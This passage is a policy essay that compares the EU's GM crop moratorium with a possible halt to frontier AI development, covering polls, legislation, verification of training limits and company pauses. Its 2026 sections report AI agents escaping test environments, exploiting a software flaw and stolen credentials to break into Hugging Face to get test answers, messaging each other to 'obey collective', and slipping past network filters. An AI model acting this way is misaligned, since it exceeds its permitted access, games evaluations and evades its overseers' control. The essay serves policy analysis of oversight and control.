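For a few years GM farming had looked as though it might spread. Oliva and Zarrilli counted six EU countries growing GM maize in 2006. Spain had 60,000 hectares, and the other five, including France and Germany, had increased their area from about 1,500 to 8,500 hectares in a year. But in 2008 France banned Monsanto's MON 810, the insect-resistant maize that most of these countries' GM farmers grew, and Germany banned it in 2009. The Commission approved one new crop for growing after the halt, a starch potato from the German company BASF, in 2010. BASF stopped selling it two years later, and an EU court annulled the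 approval in 2013.

In 2015, Directive 2015/412 made it legal for EU countries to refuse to grow an approved GM crop. A government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. If the company declines, the government can ban the crop for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use, farm policy or the effect on other growers. Ministers therefore no longer had to claim new scientific evidence that the EU's advisers would reject. Within months, 17 countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, had used the law to keep out MON 810, and Monsanto did not contest their decisions.

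The opt-out was also supposed to break the deadlock, since governments that could exempt themselves had less reason to block a crop for everyone else. But the deadlock continued in 2017, when governments again failed to agree on whether to allow two new insect-resistant maizes to be grown, and this time the Commission did not approve them on its own.

MON 810 maize, which the EU approved in 1998, is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow. Its area reached nearly 150,000 hectares in 2013 and had fallen ten years later to about 50,000, less than 1 per cent of the EU's maize. Almost all of this was in Spain, and the rest was in Portugal.

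### Gene-edited plants and the law of 2026

Newer techniques reopened the question of how to regulate GM crops. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, let breeders make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were GMOs under Directive 2001/18. The Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on them in December 2025.

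Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The law, Regulation 2026/1388, divides plants from "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Plants in the first have a limited number of changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Once authorities confirm this, the law treats them like ordinary plants, so food made from them will need no GM label. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules and need a risk assessment and approval. The law will apply from 2028, two years after it enters into force.

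Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide from the first category, however small the change in their DNA, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). These were the main traits in the dispute of the 1990s, so opponents kept the restrictions they had won on them but lost the argument over the newer methods. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list other limits, including restrictions in organic farming, unresolved concerns about patents and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

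The politics had also changed since 1999, when food companies were abandoning GM ingredients one after another. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement from opponents, who said that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". The law won the qualified majority of governments it needed, which supporters of the older GM crops had failed to get for more than 20 years. Europeans therefore seem to object more to particular products and companies than to scientists changing a plant's genes.

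### Who gained from the halt

The ministers of June 1999 can claim that the halt achieved its stated purpose. They wanted better rules on labelling and tracing, the EU passed them, and approvals resumed a month after the rules took effect. The Soviet Union, by contrast, resumed nuclear testing before the treaty meant to replace the test halt existed. But most of the five governments kept resisting GM crops after they got their rules, which makes it doubtful that labelling was ever their main concern.

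Campaigners who wanted no GM crops in European fields got nearly all of that, and it lasted long after the moratorium ended. Those who wanted GM products out of the food supply had less success. Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed, and meat from animals fed on it carries no GM label. Labelling did keep GM ingredients out of most other food, because supermarkets preferred to avoid those ingredients rather than explain them to customers. As a result, shoppers had few labelled products to choose from, although the law was meant to give them a choice.

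Seed companies lost the most, because they regained a legal route to approval but not a market for their seed. Foreign grain exporters slowly recovered much of their access. Farmers who wanted the crops also lost, except in Spain and Portugal.

The long halt probably did little for public health, since large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. It did more for people who objected to heavier use of weedkillers, corporate control of seed or GM pollen on organic farms. These objections were as much political as scientific, and until 2015 governments had no honest legal way to act on them.

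Campaigning explains why the halt began better than it explains why its effects lasted so long. By 2005 GM food was rarely front-page news in Britain, and campaigners no longer needed to win new decisions. Under the voting rules, they could stall approvals for cultivation just by keeping them unpopular enough that ministers would not vote for them.

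## Whether a campaign could obtain a halt to frontier AI

In 2023, when groups such as PauseAI had only just begun to demonstrate, Harrison used his work on the GM protests to assess whether protest could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. He thought it possible but difficult, mainly because no politicians in power seemed to want a pause.

### Harrison's assessment in 2023

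Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had just argued in *The Coming Wave* that technologies as broadly useful as electricity or the printing press always spread eventually. Harrison accepted that this might be true in the long run, but thought it a poor guide to the next few years. He also thought electricity was the wrong comparison, because individual inventors developed it without giant companies or an arms race behind them. He looked instead at technologies that people feared but that had powerful backers, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. He concluded that protest can succeed despite strategic rivalry, citing cases such as Soviet Kazakhstan, where a protest movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989.

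He chose cases in which protest might have made a difference, and in nearly all of them the technology was restrained. The cases are good evidence that a campaign can succeed against powerful interests, but they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns fail.

He saw some encouraging signs for a campaign on AI. Most Americans told pollsters they would support a pause, and a small protest during OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's visit to London in May 2023 got wide press coverage. The GM campaigners had also succeeded without mass marches. But he doubted that pressure on companies would work as it had on supermarkets, because AI companies were not building their models for short-term profit and gave many of them away free.

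He thought the lack of political allies outweighed the encouraging signs. Green parties had sat in several European governments during the GM dispute, but he did not know whether any policymaker supported an AI pause. AI had also had no trigger event, a widely reported shock like BSE in the case of GM food. By late 2026, there had been such events, and a pause had political allies.

### Five polls and two meanings of "stop"

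Public opinion has probably changed less. In April 2023, 69 per cent of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, and in July 61 per cent did. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, none of which repeated that question.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | What interviewers asked | Too fast, or slow down or stop | About right, or keep the current pace | Too slow, or speed up |
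|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% (43% slow down, 12% stop) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or move faster | 77% (47% slow down, 30% stop) | 14% | 5% |
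| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 21% | 1% |

Wording probably explains most of the gap between 12 and 30 per cent for "stop". Quinnipiac offered a stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, which sounds temporary and gives a reason. CBS offered only "stop development". It also asked about AI research in general, so people who wanted to halt the most powerful models but continue medical research, for example, had no suitable answer except "slow down". Quinnipiac attached its safety phrase to slowing down as well, but not to carrying on, which may be why so few people chose the current pace. The polls also used different samples, which may explain some of the gap.

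Quinnipiac's question is closer to what most campaigners want, and even then less than a third of respondents chose the option to stop. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) gives a far higher figure for support of a bill that contains both a pause and a permanent ban. But people who only want AI to slow down may well support a bill when they have no milder option. The sponsors had also not yet unveiled the bill, so voters were reacting to a description.

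None of the five questions mentioned other countries. In the 1950s, far more Americans supported a nuclear test halt when the question included the Russians in it, so support for an AI halt might be higher if the question said China would also observe it, and lower if it said China was pressing ahead. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

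Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, but not very different. In three of the four polls that published party figures, small majorities of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In the CBS poll, 41 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop.

### Escaped agents and a resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to get the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to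 Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) puts the number of AI agents involved at more than 1,000 and quotes some of their messages to each other, including "We should obey collective". Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had got into other organisations' systems.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A stolen answer sheet is much less frightening than the *Lucky Dragon* case, which gave newspapers 23 sick fishermen to write about and Japanese families a reason to fear their food. The theft seems to have had more effect on legislators and AI company staff than on street protest. Protesters did gather outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, and a small group held up signs at New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

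Harrison suggested in 2023 that a strike by AI safety researchers might act as a trigger. Nobody has organised one, but in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then echoed the concern. Coxon and Amodei cannot be accused of speaking outside their field, as Eisenhower could complain of the scientists who petitioned against fallout.

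Some of the alarm about AI may come from events that AI didn't cause. In November a series of outages hit air travel, banking and email. Federal officials concluded that these were not a cyberattack, but the outages still made people more worried about depending on AI. BSE similarly made people more worried about GM food, though it was a much bigger shock and killed people.

### Allies who want different things

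Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has gone furthest. In March 2026 he drafted a bill to stop the construction of new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, until Congress passed a law on AI safety. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and told them to keep their word. OpenAI had promised to halt development if capabilities reached a "critical" level before strong safeguards were in place. Sanders said OpenAI's capabilities had reached that level. Several outside experts thought he might be right, according to Nolan, but the company had not confirmed it.

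In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Under the proposal, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

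*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that the permanent ban covers some existing models, in which case it would matter more than the temporary pause.

Harrison had advised campaigners to blame particular companies for an injustice, as GM protesters had done with Monsanto, and to talk less about the probability of extinction. Sanders attacks "Big Tech oligarchs" and warns of catastrophe in the same statement.

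Most of the other new allies want something weaker. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Sanders told the companies that their own scientists had called for "a pause button". That is roughly true, but the signatories did not ask for a pause itself. A few employees have gone further, including an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the ban (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

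Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed. In November Amodei published principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among them a speed limit to keep AI systems from taking over the design of their own successors.

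The GM campaigners had no such allies at Monsanto. Support from inside the industry makes it hard to dismiss the campaign as ignorant of the technology. But executives may also like rules that hold their rivals to the same pace, and Amodei sees an advantage in companies being able to slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Their milder proposal could also become a substitute for a halt. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission hoped that a limit on fallout would allow nuclear testing to continue, and a government that wanted to continue AI development could similarly propose a limit on its pace.

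### The case against stopping

President Donald Trump rejected the call to slow down. The United States was leading China, he told reporters in September, and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could catch up and might build the same dangerous systems anyway. This is a serious objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a halt that China also observed, if each country could verify that the other had stopped.

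The same objection to a test halt weakened somewhat in 1958, after Moscow had stopped testing first and Eisenhower's scientists expected a halt to preserve the American lead. If Trump is right that the United States is ahead in AI, a mutual halt might preserve that lead too. But China has not announced a halt, and Trump seems to think of AI as a race to finish rather than one to stop while ahead.

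The expected benefits of AI are a stronger argument against a halt than any benefit Monsanto could offer shoppers. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and patients and their families would have good reason to oppose it. Campaigners can reply that people would keep the models they already use, just as Europeans kept the GM soya approved before the halt, but that would not help someone waiting for a cure that only a stronger model might find. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans are optimistic about what AI will do for science, although they are more pessimistic than optimistic about AI overall.

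Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to shutdown mechanisms. According to Giella, he told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and resist being switched off. OpenAI's agents did get into another company's computers, but Hugging Face contained them and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, so Gates was right that people could still stop them. The campaigners question whether people will still be able to stop stronger models.

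### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might win 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 in the House. He did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Newsweek that 81 per cent of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who supported AI safety. That is weak evidence of demand for a halt, because few people would tell a pollster that they opposed safety.

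The elections did give members of Congress less reason to fear campaign spending by Musk and the AI industry. In 2023 Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, which was over $140 million in the United States from 1998 to 2003. Three years later Musk alone spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton. Not all of that was about AI, but neither he nor the industry's campaign groups got much for their money.

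A law that halts AI development is still a long way off. If Hashim's figures hold, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted with them. Many Democrats would not, since several are backing milder bills. In September the outgoing Senate blocked even a Republican's proposal that developers install an emergency shutdown.

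Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. The new majority could also use spending negotiations to press him. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists this among the majority's powers.

Opponents of data centres won much more. Voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 places, by Newton's count, and Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. But analysts expected spending on AI to stay strong in 2027, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

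A town that refuses a data centre is much like Austria when it kept GM crops out of its fields but allowed GM imports. The town's residents avoid the building and the strain on the power supply, but still use AI that companies train elsewhere. Construction limits may slow the industry, but companies can keep training models on the computers they already have.

### Who could say no

In 1999 five ministers could stop GM approvals by withholding their votes, because companies needed approval to sell a new GM product in Europe. American AI companies need no such approval to train a model, so they can carry on if Congress does nothing. A minority in Congress therefore cannot impose a moratorium by withholding its votes, though it can block one.

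The approval law that Hashim expects could change this. If companies needed permission for each new frontier model, officials could stop progress by not deciding, as the Commission and the ministers did. A campaign that wants a halt might therefore gain more from a licensing bill than from a moratorium bill that cannot pass. Much would depend on details such as whether a model counted as approved when a deadline ran out. Trump's appointees would run the system until January 2029 and would be unlikely to stall it on purpose.

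The president can already act alone. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Still, they show that an administration hostile to regulation will intervene quickly when a model alarms it. Eisenhower disliked a one-sided halt but accepted a mutual one after two years in which his advisers, his allies and Khrushchev changed the choice he faced. It may be more realistic for a campaign to change what the president hears from his own officials and allied governments than to win over 67 senators.

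States have less power over training, because a company can move. Harrison gave the example of California passing strict rules and companies leaving for Texas. Texas now looks less welcoming, at least for new data centres, but companies could still move to another state or country.

The EU could keep a model off its own market, but it could not stop an American company from training it. The GM halt had the same limit, since American farmers went on planting the crops that Europe would not approve. A ban on a model would also be harder to enforce than the GM halt. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that gets round such blocks rose by 400 per cent. Member states could not easily force a halt as five of them did in 1999, because the EU's AI Act leaves them little room for stricter rules of their own on frontier models.

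Only a few companies make the advanced chips that frontier AI needs, so in principle they could cut off supply. British supermarkets were in a similar position between producers and the public, and they dropped GM ingredients because customers disliked them. The chip makers' best customers, however, are the AI companies, which want more chips. The chip makers are therefore very unlikely to stop supplying them unless a government orders it, and the United States has the most influence over the chip makers.

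AI companies could stop voluntarily at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's objection that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The Soviet test halt of March 1958 suggests how a first move can achieve more. Khrushchev stopped just after finishing a series of tests, when he had least to lose, and left his rivals to explain why they were still testing. A company that had just finished training a major model could likewise pause and challenge the others to follow.

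Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. But that promise required a smaller sacrifice than giving up the next model would. Khrushchev also had only two rivals to embarrass, and Dulles feared losing allies if the United States refused. An AI company has more competitors, some of them in China, and their customers might not care who stopped first. Rivals that wanted to stop together might also need the government's permission. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts such agreements. For now, that support would have to come from the Trump administration.

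## Whether a halt to frontier AI could be kept and ended

In 1958 everyone knew roughly what a nuclear test was, although the three governments never defined how small an explosion could be and still count. Frontier AI development has no single equivalent event. A company designs a model, trains it on thousands of specialised chips, tests it, uses it internally and then sells access to it. A halt could apply to any of these steps, but whichever was chosen, some other activity would still be allowed.

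### Training, research, release or construction

The most detailed proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as much.

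Even so, a limit on computation would not stop progress. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers also improve models through better data and algorithms, so models trained under the same limit would get stronger every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

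A narrower halt could cover only AI systems' research on their own successors. This might slow the most dangerous kind of acceleration, but an inspector could find it hard to tell a model improving its successor's code from one writing software for a customer, because the work is much the same. AI already writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026).

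| What stops | What stays allowed | The main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a computing limit | Smaller runs; all existing models | Better algorithms and data |
| AI-run research on AI | Research by people; other uses of AI | The work looks like ordinary programming |
| Release of new models | Training, testing and use inside the company | Stronger models that outsiders never see |
| New data centres | Training on existing chips | More efficient use of those chips |

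A ban on releasing models would most closely resemble the 1963 treaty. Companies would keep building new models out of public sight, as the weapons laboratories kept testing underground. Such a ban would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models got out during a test.

### Finding the chips and checking how companies use them

Verification proposals concentrate on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out one such scheme in a scenario called Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Combined with the draft treaty, it suggests a procedure of this kind:

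1. Each government declares its data centres and the chips in them.
2. Investigators trace other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. They also look for unusual power use and rely on informants.
3. Chip makers sell new chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the sales.
4. Inspectors visit data centres to count the chips. They can exempt those with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run.
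5. In the remaining data centres, monitors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had ten million AI chips, that would leave 150,000 untraced. By a rough calculation, a hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, could reach the draft treaty's limit in about seven weeks. Enforcing such a low limit would mean finding small groups of chips as well as giant data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so exempting small sites could create a loophole.

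According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's group answers that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly. This is a good argument while the open projects continue, but during a complete halt a secret project would only have to pass models that had stopped improving.

A nuclear explosion was in one respect easier to detect than an AI training run, because it produced a tremor or airborne debris that other countries could pick up. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre used to answer customers' questions. Outsiders can see the building without knowing what its chips are doing.

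In another respect AI is easier to monitor than nuclear tests. Seismologists had to watch the whole Soviet Union for tremors, whereas large data centres stay in one place and inspectors would know where most of them are. But inspectors would need regular access to every data centre, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year. Data centres hold trade secrets and military work, so both governments would have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

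### Whether arms control is a useful model

Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the history of arms control an "inadequate model" for AI. Most of his reasons come from a report Anthropic published in June 2026. Earlier verification systems took decades to build, and there is much less time to build one for AI. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other purposes. Any company or country that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Goldstein adds that China is unlikely to cooperate and that its interest in safeguards is mostly a way to blunt the American advantage. He still thinks an attempt at control may be imperative.

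Governments have halted a technology before without a finished verification system, which weakens the objection that building one would take too long. The test halt of 1958 began with an experts' report and no inspectors, and the 1963 treaty relied on what each country could detect on its own. *The Scramble*, an essay from September 2026, argues that in a crisis governments would have to use the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records they already had, and that researchers should therefore work on methods that are ready to use. Such methods could probably find a large new data centre, but spies and satellites would have more trouble finding out what was being trained in an existing one.

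The incentive to cheat is a harder problem. Khrushchev's secret preparations gained him several months of testing in 1961 but did not overturn the military balance. A secret lead in AI could grow faster, because a stronger model might help its owner build the next one. If that effect is large, a violation that would have been tolerable under a test ban could give the violator a decisive lead in AI.

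*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two countries, calculates how much time each would have to react. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, since it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that secretly restarted after two years would close the same gap in less than six months.

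The less time each country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter the other from cheating. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's complete pause would last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040.

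Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, so the dates deserve little weight. In his model, growth in computing power shortens the time to react, and this trend is more convincing than the dates. A training halt would therefore probably last longer if governments also limited new data centres, but this would make the halt much more expensive.

### The cost of stopping new models and of stopping existing ones

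Verifying a halt would be cheap by the industry's standards. The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The larger losses would be the benefits that companies, governments and the public gave up.

Users would at first lose very little from a halt to new training, since they would keep the models they had. In Gan's baseline, a company at full speed spends half its computing power on developing stronger models, and during a halt it could use those chips to serve customers or study safety. But users would miss out on improvements, which might include important medical discoveries.

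Investors and chip makers would lose sooner, because they have planned for continued growth. Goldstein reports that the industry's total computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022 and that TSMC has annual revenue of $165 billion. If AI companies could not train larger models, they would have less reason to keep buying chips at that rate. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and give up America's technological lead.

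That lead now matters militarily. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand software flaws in supposedly secure networks, and the company has reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 1958 Eisenhower's scientists could tell him that his laboratories already had most of the data they needed. An AI company is unlikely to say that it can do without its next model, because each model so far has been much more useful than the last.

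Shutting down existing services would cost far more and affect people immediately. Companies that write most of their software with AI would have to change how they work at once. A shutdown would also lead most voters to side with the industry. Ministers avoided that problem in 1999 by leaving approved soya on the market.

A halt that bans training but lets data centres keep serving customers would cost less than switching off every large data centre, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors could confirm a full shutdown from the electricity supply. If the data centres stay open, their chips could still be used for training, and inspectors would have to work out whether they were.

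### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

A company can pause some of its AI development on its own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It suspended research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, on its newest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued.

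On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, got out through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested the system. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that the pause had ended on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days.

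OpenAI reported that stopping had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Customers kept their existing services throughout, and the company did not plan to charge them for the monitoring.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, saw no need to slow down. In September the heads of both companies announced slowdowns, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

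These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly and start again, which some sceptics of a halt might doubt, but weak evidence that one could stop for a year. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. That condition was a technical repair that engineers could finish in days. Making sure that a much stronger model is safe might take years, and a company that waited alone would fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again.

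### The American–Chinese talks

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

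The American side was careful to limit what it had accepted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent was more positive on 10 November, expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

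Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes a broader safety agreement but gives no terms, and BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, which makes it a weak source for such a claim. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

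The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange they had promised for November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government has announced anything that would slow AI development. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump used the summit to oppose global AI rules. The incident channel could still help in a crisis, for instance if one country's escaped AI agents attacked the other's computers and the attack looked deliberate.

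The talks might also matter more than their first results suggest. In 1958 Eisenhower agreed only to let scientists study how to verify a test halt, and within months his officials felt that this had made a halt hard to refuse. But the present dialogue covers risks, incidents and the testing of new models, not how to verify a halt, so it implies no promise to stop building models.

### What would continue during a halt

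Soviet designers spent the nuclear halt preparing new weapons, and had many ready when Khrushchev ordered tests to resume. Under a limit on training, AI researchers could similarly develop better algorithms in small experiments, collect data and plan the runs they would start the day the limit ended. If companies also kept installing chips at the rate Gan assumes, the world would have 16 times as much computing power after two years. Gan expects research to speed up by only the square root of that increase, which would still make it four times as fast with the same models.

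The end of a halt would therefore favour whoever had the most chips and the best unused ideas. The United States now has better access to chips, so it might gain more than China from a halt that still allowed construction. China would have good reason to object to those terms, or to use the time to catch up in chip making. A country that had secretly trained models during the halt would gain even more.

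Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports open research during a slowdown, so that everyone could learn which methods were dangerous and stop using them. Plan A includes such openness. Sharing research openly would reduce the benefit of preparing in secret, but it would also give the follower the leader's methods, which American companies and officials have tried hard to protect.

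Plan A would also allow the two countries to undo progress if the agreement failed. Each could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or both could build data centres abroad, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Neither government seems likely to accept this soon. Each would give a rival power over equipment that its economy and armed forces used every day, and the host countries might not want to be targets.

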